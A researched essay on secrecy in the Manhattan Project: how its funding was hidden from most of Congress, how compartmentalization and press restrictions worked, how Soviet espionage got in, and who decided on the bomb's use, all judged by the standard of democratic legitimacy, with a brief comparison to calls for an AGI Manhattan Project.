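# Secrecy in the Manhattan Project and the Legitimacy of Unilateral National Weapons Programs

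## What was the Manhattan Project, and what would make such a program legitimate?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that designed and built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from the summer of 1942, with British help, and in August 1945 American aircraft dropped two of its bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It cost about $2 billion and employed more than 120,000 people, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). Yet only a handful of people in the government knew about all of it. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) traces several practices of later secret programs to the project: compartmentalization (telling each worker only what the job requires), "black" budgets that conceal the purpose of public money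 from most legislators, and minimal notice to Congress.

People who argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, cite this history as both a model and a warning. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that a commission advising Congress called in 2024 for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the United States is in a race that it intends to win. Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison helpful where it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals.

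### The bomb and its factories

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, releasing a great deal of energy and usually two or more neutrons. If enough uranium-235 is close together (a "critical mass"), those neutrons split more nuclei, and the reaction multiplies until the material blows itself apart. Getting enough uranium-235 was the hard part, because it makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain such a reaction. The two are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them using a weight difference of just over 1 percent. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), a history published by the US Department of Energy, one laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate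 a single gram. British scientists estimated in 1941 that a bomb would need about ten kilograms.

The Army therefore built plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that repeated tiny separations on an enormous scale. One used magnets and wiring made with almost 15,000 tons of silver borrowed from the Treasury, and another filled a U-shaped row of buildings half a mile long. A second route to a bomb used plutonium, an element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium, but making it in quantity took large reactors and chemical plants, which the project built at Hanford, Washington. Physicists could propose a bomb, but no university could have paid for these plants, so the decision to build it belonged to a government from the start.

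### From the discovery of fission to the first Soviet test

Chemists in Berlin discovered fission nine months before the war began, and refugee physicists in the United States feared that German scientists would turn it into a weapon first. The dates below come from Gosling, except that of the Soviet test, which comes from Burr's (2009) introduction to declassified American documents about the test's detection.

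| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium nuclei in Berlin; Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explain the result |
| 2 August 1939 | Albert Einstein writes to President Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" are conceivable |
| October 1939 | Roosevelt sets up a committee to study uranium |
| June 1940 | Roosevelt creates the National Defense Research Committee under Vannevar Bush, who takes over the uranium work |
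| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD Committee concludes that a bomb is feasible |
| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt tells Bush to find out whether a bomb is possible and what it would cost |
| 7 December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor, bringing the United States into the war |
| 19 January 1942 | Roosevelt returns Bush's latest report with a handwritten "OK" |
| August–September 1942 | The Army establishes the Manhattan Engineer District and puts Leslie Groves in command |
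| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale production plants |
| Spring 1943 | Bomb design begins at Los Alamos, New Mexico |
| 12 April 1945 | Roosevelt dies and Harry Truman becomes President |
| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| June 1945 | The Interim Committee, a secret advisory group, recommends using the bomb without warning; scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago propose a demonstration first |
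| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos scientists test a plutonium bomb in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Truman announces the first raid to the public |
| 14 August 1945 | Japan surrenders |
| 14 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan for international control of atomic energy |
| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, which creates a civilian commission to take over the program |
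| December 1946–January 1947 | Soviet opposition leaves the Baruch Plan without effect |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan |

Eight people appear repeatedly in these events.

- Franklin D. Roosevelt, President until April 1945, approved the program stage by stage.
- Harry S. Truman, a senator and briefly Vice President, inherited the bomb when Roosevelt died and was President when it was used.
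- Henry L. Stimson, Secretary of War, oversaw the project from the cabinet and chaired the Interim Committee.
- Vannevar Bush ran the government's wartime science organisation and took the case for a bomb to Roosevelt.
- Leslie R. Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, commanded the project.
- J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist, directed the laboratory at Los Alamos.
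- Leo Szilard, a physicist and refugee from Hungary, helped Einstein draft the letter to Roosevelt and later opposed the bomb's use on Japan.
- James F. Byrnes, Secretary of State from July 1945, advised Truman on the bomb.

Only Roosevelt and Truman held elective office while they dealt with the bomb, and Truman came to it late. He had been President for twelve days when Stimson (1945), in his *Letter from Secretary of War Henry Stimson to President Harry S. Truman*, asked to see him about a highly secret matter, which Stimson still did not name. The circle of officials involved was still small in July, when Truman was at Potsdam, near Berlin, to meet the British and Soviet leaders. Stimson's aide Harrison sent Stimson a telegram there, now in the *Department of the Army Files*, that reported the first test in the language of surgery ("Operated on this morning"). Stimson took it straight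 to Truman and Byrnes.

### Legitimacy, legality and results

A decision is legitimate if it was rightfully made. This depends on who authorised it, how they deliberated and whom they answer to.

A lawful decision can fall short of that. Congress voted the money for the bomb, but its leaders had hidden the sums in larger bills, and most of the members who voted did not know what the money was for. Conversely, a decision that departs from the usual requirements of law may be justified. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller insisted that laws must be public, yet he accepted that an emergency might justify an exception, and his example was research into a new weapon. *The Many Faces of Secrecy* suggests that he may have had the Manhattan Project in mind.

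A program's legitimacy is also separate from its results. When Roosevelt approved the production plants in December 1942, American officials feared that Germany was ahead. Gosling writes that the German effort had already foundered by the middle of that year, but the Allies did not learn this until 1944. If the right person makes a decision on the best available evidence, it does not become illegitimate because the evidence was wrong. Similarly, if the bomb shortened the war, that counts in favour of having built it but does not settle whether so few people were entitled to decide.

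### Who authorised it?

Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb project in steps, and sources differ on when he gave the order to go ahead. The National Constitution Center dates it to 9 October 1941. Gosling writes that at a meeting that day, Roosevelt let Bush investigate feasibility and cost but required him to get further permission before moving to production. Three months later Roosevelt returned Bush's next report with his "OK" and the advice to keep it "in your own safe". In his chronology, Gosling treats that note as approval to produce the bomb. Roosevelt gave the Army the job of building the plants in June 1942 and approved about $500 million for full-scale production in December. Gosling concludes that "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project," and he calls the December approval inevitable in light of the earlier ones.

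An elected President's approval at each stage gives a program real authority, especially in wartime. But when a commitment grows step by step, no one may ever ask whether the whole program should go ahead. So for each later decision, it matters whether someone with the authority to refuse actually had a choice, or was only presented with the next step of a plan already under way.

### Could anyone outside the program deliberate on it or check it?

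From December 1941, broad policy rested mainly with a Top Policy Group of five: Bush, Stimson, Vice President Henry Wallace, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, and James Conant, the president of Harvard and effectively Bush's deputy. Gosling counts it as an advantage that secrecy allowed decisions "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". Secrecy certainly helped Groves move fast, but those considerations include the objections of people with responsibilities other than finishing the project.

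The legal scholar Pozen (2010) argues in *Deep Secrecy* that it matters what kinds of people share a secret, as well as how many. He imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader. If only intelligence officers know of it, they are likely to see it in much the same way, but if a few Justice Department lawyers also know, someone will probably object that it is illegal.

Pozen develops a distinction between deep and shallow secrets, which the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced in 1988 and the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied to government in 1996. A secret is deep when officials hide its existence, so outsiders cannot ask about it or object to it. It is shallow when outsiders know that officials are withholding something but do not know what it is.

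The existence of an atomic bomb program was a deep secret to most American voters until Hiroshima, because they did not know there was anything to ask about. Part of the program was only a shallow secret to Truman, then a senator, who knew that something was being withheld and could press for more. He had noticed large sums going to something labelled only "Expediting Production", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, and asked Stimson to explain. In the transcript of their telephone call of 17 June 1943, Stimson tells him that a plant at Pasco, Washington, was "part of a very important secret development" known to "two or three men in the whole world". (Taken as a description of the bomb project, that was an exaggeration, since the Top Policy Group alone had five members.) Truman let the matter drop.

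Pozen treats the depth of a secret as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it. The bomb program was a very deep secret by those measures, but not a perfectly kept one. The Federation of American Scientists counts more than 1,500 leak investigations, and many of the project's workers knew they were helping with something secret, though they learned what it was only when the radio reported the bombing of Hiroshima.

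Whether the Manhattan Project was a shallow or a deep secret depends on how one describes it. It was shallow if the secret was that the government was developing new weapons, which everyone in 1943 expected, and deep if the secret was that it was developing a nuclear weapon, which hardly anyone expected. Pozen leaves the choice of description open in principle, but he cites the bomb as a case where what people already knew gave them no meaningful notice. The narrower description seems better for judging legitimacy, because a voter who wanted to argue about a weapon that could destroy a city, or about the arms race that might follow, would have needed to know that the weapon was nuclear.

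### Could it be revisited when its reason changed?

The program began as insurance against a German bomb. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first American test, and work continued towards use against Japan. There may have been good reasons to continue, but they were different from the original one, and someone had to weigh them afresh. An appeal to emergency therefore needs a time limit. *The Many Faces of Secrecy* describes the Manhattan Project as a response to extreme emergency that was limited in time, and such an excuse weakens once the emergency has passed or changed.

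The public's chance to reconsider depends on timing too. Pozen argues that disclosure does most to reduce a secret's depth when it comes early enough for people to influence the policy. In his assassination example, telling the public immediately after the killing is already too late. The American announcement of August 1945 came just as late. According to *Prologue Magazine*, officials had spent weeks drafting it for release once the first bomb had fallen on a Japanese target. Any approval that Congress or the public then gave came after they could no longer change the decision.

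Truman later stated a more generous principle. When he announced the Soviet test in September 1949, he said that Americans, "to the fullest extent consistent with national security, are entitled to be informed" of developments in atomic energy (Truman Library, 1949). The qualification matters a great deal, because the government that holds the secret also decides what national security allows.

### What standing did foreigners have?

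The Manhattan Project was largely unilateral, meaning that one state started and directed it without the agreement of the other states it would affect. Britain was a partial exception. Its scientists had argued early on that a bomb was practicable, and its government accepted American leadership, reluctantly in Gosling's account, and sent people to every project site. The Soviet Union, also an ally against Germany, was told far less. When Truman told Stalin on 24 July 1945 that the United States had tested a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew of the program through secret channels.

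Pozen holds that a government has a weaker duty to inform foreigners than its own citizens, even when the foreigners stand to suffer more from what it is hiding. That is hard to dispute for a wartime enemy, since warning the target may defeat the operation. But his point about access to information does not settle how much weight American officials owed to the lives of Japanese civilians, or whether countries that would have to live with the bomb after the war had some claim to a say in its introduction. American voters could at least punish a President at the next election. Other countries had no such recourse, though their governments could bargain with Washington over the bomb or try to build one themselves.

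## How was the bomb paid for and kept from Congress?

Under the US Constitution, the government may spend only money that Congress has appropriated, so Roosevelt could start a bomb program but needed Congress to fund it. At first, officials used money that Congress had already appropriated for other military purposes. In 1944, when that money no longer covered the cost, they told a few congressional leaders about the bomb and asked them to hide new funds in the Army's budget.

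### Spending without asking, 1939–1943

The concealment began while the sums were still small. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, notes that the Bureau of Standards, the government's physics laboratory, supported the uranium committee of 1939 without Congress's knowledge. In December 1941 Bush told the Top Policy Group that the next round of research, engineering plans and pilot plants would cost four or five million dollars. The physicist Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, records that a Budget Bureau official attended that meeting. The executive branch's budget office therefore knew of the work more than two years before the Speaker of the House did.

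The estimates then grew quickly. When the Army took over construction in 1942, the civilian scientists kept a budget of about $30 million for university research and pilot plants, according to Gosling. Groves recalled in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that in September of that year nobody expected the whole project to cost as much as $100 million (extracted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending*, 2025). By the end of the year Bush was asking Roosevelt for about $400 million.

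In a letter to Roosevelt, excerpted in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011), Bush warned that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the funding request before an appropriations committee. He recommended that Roosevelt ask Congress in the spring for $315 million, on top of the money already allocated, to spend at his own discretion. Congress would still have approved the money, but no committee would have examined what it was for.

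Bush avoided the committees partly because Congress leaked, and a leak could reach Germany. Wellerstein finds in Bush's other correspondence that he also feared no appropriations committee would ever understand that the bomb was a worthwhile gamble and not science fiction. Wellerstein thinks Bush was probably right about that. But this second reason amounts to a worry that Congress might refuse if asked, which has nothing to do with the enemy. Deciding whether to risk public money on a long shot is a large part of an appropriations committee's job.

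Bush's estimate also turned out to be far too low. Groves, quoted by Pry, put the project's allocations at about $2.3 billion, of which it had spent $2.191 billion by the end of 1946. That is more than five times Bush's figure. Bush had little basis for a better estimate, since nobody had built such plants before. Still, an agency with an overrun that large would normally have to go back to Congress and explain it.

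Groves described a simpler method of funding than the one Bush had proposed. In the early years his plans changed too fast for regular budgeting, so the War Department gave him money from its existing funds when he needed it. Most of the money before July 1945 came from two accounts, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production". Congress had approved both accounts for the general war effort, and neither name suggested a new weapon.

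### What the congressional leaders agreed to in 1944

By 1944 these accounts could no longer fund the project. Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* congressional reporter who has reconstructed the episode from archives, explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that officials feared Germany might be moving faster and decided that diverted money was not enough. Groves said simply that he had to ask for new funds for fiscal years 1945 and 1946. Fiscal 1945 began in July 1944, so the request had to go into a bill that Congress would pass that year.

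Stimson, Marshall and Bush went first to the leaders of the House: Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. According to Groves's account in Pry, Stimson went through the spending so far, the money still needed and the construction schedule. Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into American war plans, and Bush described the science and the likely power of the weapon. The three leaders approved "without reservation" and said the Appropriations Committee would need no further explanation.

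They also agreed on how to get the funding through Congress. The War Department would tell Rayburn in advance where the requests were in the bill, and Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin. The three would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee that they had discussed the matter with Stimson and Marshall and that nobody should question those items. Other members would hear only the most general reasons for the special treatment.

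A similar meeting in the Senate included Majority Leader Alben Barkley, Minority Leader Wallace White, and Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges, the senior members of the subcommittee on military appropriations. Edmondson told Statecraft that one of the senators was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to say where he was going, even to his staff. Thomas wrote in his memoir that he had never heard the word "fission" before that day. According to Pry, Marshall briefed all the leaders, but Edmondson found that Stimson had complained in his diary that Marshall could not come to the Senate meeting. The diary is better evidence because Stimson kept it at the time.

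Counts of the legislators who knew vary slightly. Pry names seven, the three representatives and four senators above. Statecraft's introduction to the interview gives eight, while Edmondson says "seven or eight". Seven is the safer number for the 1944 briefings because all seven are named. Three of them (Martin, White and Bridges) were Republicans, so a Democratic administration had let leading members of the opposition into the secret. In Pozen's terms, that made the secret a little shallower. But the administration had asked the seven for money and silence together, and there is no sign that they took independent advice on whether the bomb would work or how it would affect the world after the war.

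According to Edmondson, the leaders hid $800 million in 1944 under the item "Expediting Production", more than a third of the project's spending through the end of 1946. The published report of the committee's hearings justified the item by the need to give the armed forces modern equipment. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody had asked about it. One senator objected that a different provision had little to do with the military, and members argued in the hearings about the ratio of officers to maintenance staff in the air forces. Edmondson could not tell whether the leaders had discouraged questions beforehand or the phrase had attracted no attention.

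According to Edmondson, Tim Weiner, a journalist who wrote a book on secret military spending, regards this line of the 1944 bill as the first black budget. Wellerstein traces the idea to Bush's 1942 letter. The two accounts are largely compatible, since Bush stated the principle that Congress should pay without inquiring and the leaders of 1944 turned it into a procedure. During the Cold War, officials used similar labels to hide many other activities.

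### Patterson, Engel and the limits of a closed session

The arrangement worked on the House floor, but less well with members whose job was to examine Army spending. The War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) details the difficulty. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, wrote it for Stimson on 25 February, when Groves's factories were running and the project was short of money again.

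Patterson, who supervised the "Expediting Production" funds, reminded Stimson that getting money from Congress while keeping the secret had been a constant problem. He and Marshall had testified about the project to the House subcommittee on military appropriations, in closed sessions and off the record. They had mentioned it "in a general way" and said it was the reason for the large sums under the two headings. Members of the subcommittee therefore knew that the headings covered something besides ordinary construction and munitions, but they did not know what.

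Other members of Congress heard about the project from constituents, who told them of great waste and expensive housing. The project had trouble finding enough workers and had, as Patterson put it, "an air of mystery about it". He reported that Congress was growing restless over the project's size and because members could learn nothing official about its nature.

Two weeks earlier he had gone before the House subcommittee on deficiencies, which handled requests for money outside the regular annual bills. The War Department wanted permission to move other appropriations into "Expediting Production". In closed session Patterson told the members that:

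- the money was for something called the Manhattan District project;
- the project was of the most secret character, and the department was working on it at the President's direction;
- it was most important to winning the war;
- it had already cost $1.2 billion.

Patterson declined to answer several other questions from the members and did not record what those questions were. He wrote that the subcommittee "did not indicate any opposition". The members had learned the project's name, the President's interest in it and its total cost, which was over half of what the project would spend by the end of 1946. They had not been told that the product was a bomb.

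Members of Congress who wanted to see the project for themselves were also refused. In March 1941 the Senate had set up a committee under Truman to investigate the defence program. The Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program* lists among its members Monrad Wallgren of Washington, the state where the Army built the Hanford plutonium works. When the committee decided to inspect the site, near Pasco, the War Department refused, and Stimson corresponded with the committee about it. Pry believes that an investigation by Truman could have exposed the project. Truman had given way when Stimson asked him to, but Wellerstein, citing David McCullough's biography, says that Truman came to some understanding of the project's goal and disclosed it to a constituent.

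Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee on military appropriations, was harder to put off. Edmondson told Statecraft that Engel travelled to military sites at his own expense to look for waste, and became suspicious of Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him in. Early in 1944 he insisted on visiting at once, but Patterson talked him out of it, "at least for the time being". A year later Engel wrote to Stimson, and his colleague John Taber warned Patterson that he was very unhappy at getting no details.

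Patterson and Groves met Engel and another representative, Richard Wigglesworth, in Taber's office on 24 February 1945. The War Department memorandum gives Patterson's version of the conversation. He began by telling Engel that it had been indiscreet to dictate such a letter to a stenographer. He then vouched for the project by saying that Bush backed it, the country's most capable companies were doing the work, Groves gave it all his time, and Stimson had discussed it with the Speaker. Patterson also said that he did not know the nature of the project himself. Either he misled three members of the House, or the man who controlled one of the project's two main sources of money could not have told Congress what it was buying.

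Engel answered that, as a member of the Appropriations Committee, he had a duty to ask what the department was spending public money on. He said he had "gone the limit" and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. This was a serious threat because the House was due to debate the deficiencies bill four days later, and Engel could have raised the matter publicly then.

Taber and Wigglesworth, whom Patterson found most friendly, suggested that the department show Engel a rough breakdown of costs for land, roads, housing and industrial facilities. Engel indicated that this might do, though he still wanted to visit Tennessee. Patterson recommended the breakdown to Stimson because he believed it would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel could have used it to judge whether the Army was overpaying for houses, but not to learn the purposes he had asked about.

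Patterson also proposed that Stimson talk to the leaders and the chairmen of the Appropriations Committees about sending two senators and two representatives to the main plants. The leaders would choose people of outstanding discretion. So by early 1945 the official in charge of the money thought that more members of Congress could safely be told about the project. Roosevelt later approved a visit to Oak Ridge by Engel and a handful of colleagues, but Edmondson believes that it took place only after Truman had become President and approved it again. She found no record of what Engel thought of it. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, but Edmondson warns against taking everything he said at face value.

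The memorandum complicates two familiar accounts of what Congress knew. One is the claim that "Congress was not informed", which Pry quotes from an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and calls a myth. The other is a story Senator Millard Tydings told in 1947. He said that Marshall asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and told it not to ask why, and that the committee asked whether a billion would be enough. Tydings was paraphrasing an exchange in another chamber, and the committee may really have been that obliging. But members of the House did ask questions, and the War Department refused to answer them. Pry is right that the bomb depended on Congress, but most of the members involved helped by not insisting on answers.

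### How the secret was kept from workers and readers

Roosevelt made the Army responsible for security across the whole project, according to the Department of Energy's *The Army and the Origins of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*. He wrote in *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* that the work must be "even more drastically guarded" than other highly secret war developments.

Groves kept the project secret mainly through compartmentalization. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, supervisors divided employees into small teams and forbade them to inspect or discuss one another's work. The Army also split up the plants' blueprints so that no one could infer the whole from a part, told companies not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

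Even the senior scientists worked under such limits. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, agreed that Chicago and Los Alamos could share only information that would help the work at both places. The agreement listed the people who could exchange it and excluded information about production reactors, weapons and the timetable. Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago to discuss the most sensitive matters.

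Many scientists thought that compartmentalization slowed the work. Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that it had kept people from realising that they could make enough uranium-235 for bombs, and that "we could have had it eighteen months earlier". The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the policy meant doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". Szilard's figure is a guess, and he had quarrelled with the Army's methods. But people Groves trusted made milder complaints. Compton proposed in December 1942 that more of the responsible scientists should be exempt from the restrictions, and Groves's own scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the Chicago rules were too tight.

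Compartmentalization also had a political effect, because workers who did not know what they were making could not object to it or warn their representatives about it. The Nuclear Museum describes how every worker, from scientist to construction hand, signed a pledge of silence, and how the Army read their mail. Even the governor of Tennessee received no explanation when the government took thousands of acres at Oak Ridge and gave more than a thousand residents three weeks to leave, according to Pry.

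Scientists were the first to restrict publication. Refugee physicists proposed in 1939 that their colleagues stop publishing on fission, and by 1940 a committee of the National Research Council had persuaded most American researchers to hold back sensitive papers. After the Army took charge, Byron Price, the government's wartime director of censorship, oversaw efforts to keep the project out of the press. The Nuclear Museum notes that some stories about the "secret cities" appeared anyway.

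Groves followed three principles for press coverage, which he described in a memoir passage quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025). Newspapers should print nothing that revealed vital information and nothing that drew attention to any part of the project. It was especially important to keep such matters out of publications likely to reach an enemy agent or anyone who knew enough science to guess what was going on. The last principle was sensible as a precaution against German physicists, but it also applied to the American readers best able to tell the public what an atomic bomb would mean.

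According to the official history that the Federation of American Scientists summarises, the security force investigated more than 1,500 leak cases, in addition to over 1,000 general cases of subversion, about 200 of suspected sabotage and about 100 of suspected espionage. Most leaks seem to have been careless talk. An employee who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South alarmed investigators by preaching about the "devastating energy" in tiny amounts of uranium-235, which they compared unfavourably with the power of God. The investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and judged it harmless.

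### Soviet intelligence got in early

The agents who looked into sermons also had to deal with Soviet espionage. By February 1943 American counterintelligence knew that the Soviet Union was getting information from the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, California, where scientists were working on the bomb project. Communists and sympathisers on the staff passed it to party members, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. The laboratory dismissed the employees, and the Army drafted those it could and posted them where it could watch them. Within about a year another Berkeley scientist was giving Soviet officials information on reactors and on the newly arrived British scientists.

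By early 1944, a Soviet agent with an engineering background had recruited contacts at the Metallurgical Laboratory. He had already sent considerable technical information to the Soviet consulate in New York when the FBI discovered him that April. The most useful espionage took place at Los Alamos, where Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team, and David Greenglass, an American Army sergeant, supplied details of the bomb. Project security officers learned of the Los Alamos espionage only after the war. They found no German or Japanese espionage against the project, although a report from early 1944 mentioned "suspicious indications".

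The timing of Soviet espionage weakens the case for keeping Congress out. A Soviet consulate was receiving information about the atomic project by February 1943, about a year before Rayburn and his colleagues heard of it. By the time Engel was asking in vain what the Oak Ridge money was for, Soviet intelligence had, or had recently lost, sources at three of the project's laboratories. Pry concludes that the secrecy succeeded against Germany and Japan but failed against the Soviet Union.

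The secrecy may still have helped against Germany and Japan, since the United States was at war with both and Soviet spies had no reason to share what they found with either. An open appropriations debate would not have made Soviet spying any harder. But the espionage undermines the assumption that each additional person kept in ignorance made the secret safer. The spies were scientists, technicians and a soldier who had access because their work required it, so barring Engel from Oak Ridge did nothing to stop them.

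### Did speed and surprise require it?

Officials gave serious reasons for the secrecy. They wanted to keep Germany from learning of the American effort and speeding up its own, to prevent sabotage, and to use the weapon with the greatest possible surprise. Gosling adds that Groves could concentrate on running the project because he knew money would come as long as the White House supported him. Groves put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes and skipped the pilot plants that manufacturers normally build first. An ordinary committee might well have objected, and a few months' delay would have mattered greatly if Germany had been as close to a bomb as the Americans feared.

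There is also evidence that legislators talked. Besides Truman's indiscretion, Edmondson told Statecraft that Rayburn once found one of the briefed congressmen telling a reporter about the hidden money. Rayburn took the reporter aside and said that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter did not. One of only seven people chosen for their discretion had revealed the secret, and wartime loyalty, backed by censorship, kept it from spreading further. Briefing all 531 members of Congress would almost certainly have ended the secret.

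But officials could have told more than seven members without telling all of Congress. They could have briefed the appropriations subcommittees that were already meeting in closed session, or given a full account to a few sceptical members such as Engel. Patterson's proposal for a visiting party suggests that by 1945 the department itself saw no great danger in telling a few more members. The case for speed was even weaker by then, since the 1944 money had passed without debate and most of the construction was finished. Groves also did not treat security as absolute when it got in his way. He cleared Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos over the doubts of Army counterintelligence because he thought him "absolutely essential", and later explained that speed was paramount.

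Bush offered a different defence in his 1949 book *Modern Arms and Free Men*, which Pry quotes. He argued that a member of Congress succeeds by judging whom to trust, and that Congress put billions into the bomb because members trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson. This is a fair description of how the money passed, and legislators often rely on one another's judgment. But they usually know roughly what the question is and can withdraw their trust if the answers are bad. In the same passage, Bush says that Congress can "look in and check", and calls this its prerogative and duty. Truman's committee and Engel had tried to do that. A vote obtained this way may or may not count as consent, but it was not the check Bush described.

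The argument that surprise required secrecy also applied to less of the program as the war went on. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, dated 23 April 1945, Groves (1945) wrote that the program's purpose was to win the war sooner and save American lives. He added that the country's future would be "much safer" if it continued to lead in atomic weapons. Keeping that lead was a peacetime policy that later Congresses would have to fund, and officials could have put it to a closed committee without warning Japan.

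## Who decided that the bomb would be used?

Truman never signed an order to drop an atomic bomb. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents* reproduces part of an interview from about 1963 in which Groves complained that recent writers imagined a formal paper, with the President naming a place and a date. "That is not the way it was done," Groves said. The War Department issued the order on 25 July 1945. Over the preceding period of nearly four years, small groups had settled how to build the bomb, whom to share it with and where to drop it, but had spent much less time on whether to use it.

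### How the target changed from Germany to Japan

On 9 October 1941, Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible. Gosling places only one other person at the meeting, Vice President Wallace. They discussed the British findings, the cost and the time a bomb might take. Wallace was the only elected politician in the Top Policy Group, the five men who oversaw broad policy from that winter. His term ended in January 1945, and Roosevelt did not tell his successor, Truman, about the project.

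Roosevelt left few records of what he thought the bomb was for. In October 1939 he told Alexander Sachs, the economist who brought him Einstein's letter, that the aim was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up". In June 1942 Bush and Conant sent him their plan for full-scale production, and he initialled it. They described the plants in detail and predicted an explosion equal to several thousand tons of TNT, but they did not discuss whether the United States would use such a weapon first or keep it as a deterrent.

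According to Bush's notes, he and Roosevelt spoke briefly in June 1943 about using the bomb against Japan or its fleet. Bush tried to explain that the emphasis of the work would change if Japan were the target, but thought he had failed to make this clear. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and agreed in a secret memorandum that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese".

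By the following April, Groves was writing that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". This is hard to reconcile with the program's origins, or with a story Groves told twenty years later. He recalled that in December 1944 Roosevelt, discouraged by a German counter-offensive, asked whether the bomb could be ready for use against Germany, and that he told Roosevelt it could not. Neither Groves nor Stimson mentioned this exchange in their notes from the time, so the account rests on Groves's memory. If he remembered correctly, the President did not know that his planners had ruled out Germany as a target.

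Allied intelligence learned during 1944 that Germany was far from building a bomb. There is no record of a meeting at which anyone then asked whether the program should continue, or for what purpose. The closest thing to a review was a memorandum that Bush and Conant sent Stimson on 30 September 1944, included in Burr's (2005) collection of declassified documents, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. Bush and Conant warned of hydrogen bombs and an arms race, and argued for international inspection. They were concerned with the world after the war and assumed the bomb would be completed. The plants were largely built by then and Japan was still fighting, so nobody needed new authorisation to continue.

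### How Britain gave its consent

Roosevelt had also given Churchill a veto over the bomb's use. In the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943, the two leaders joined their countries' atomic work and promised not to use the weapon against anyone else "without each other's consent". The Speaker of the House did not learn of the bomb until about six months later.

*Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) reconstructs how the British used this veto. Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, their military representative in Washington, told London on 30 April 1945 that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of British atomic work, discussed what form the consent should take, and Churchill initialled the text on 1 July.

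Wilson delivered Britain's consent to the use of the bomb at the Pentagon on 4 July, the day before Britain's general election. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, Stimson chaired the meeting, and the other members present were Wilson, Bush and the Canadian minister C. D. Howe. Groves, Harrison, the physicist James Chadwick and Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, attended by invitation. The committee "took note" that the two governments had agreed. Hymans points out that the consent set no limit on the number of bombs or the choice of targets in Japan.

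Wilson spoke for the British government, but Churchill had kept most of its members from knowing enough to object. In March 1944 Anderson proposed briefing the War Cabinet, the service ministers and the chiefs of staff. Churchill refused and wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as Prime Minister during the Potsdam conference and so had to answer for the bombings, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

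Some of the few who did know had reservations. Halifax went to Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, wrote in March 1945 that Britain could not intervene in the American debate over use, but he was sure the Americans would make some international proposal before they dropped the bomb.

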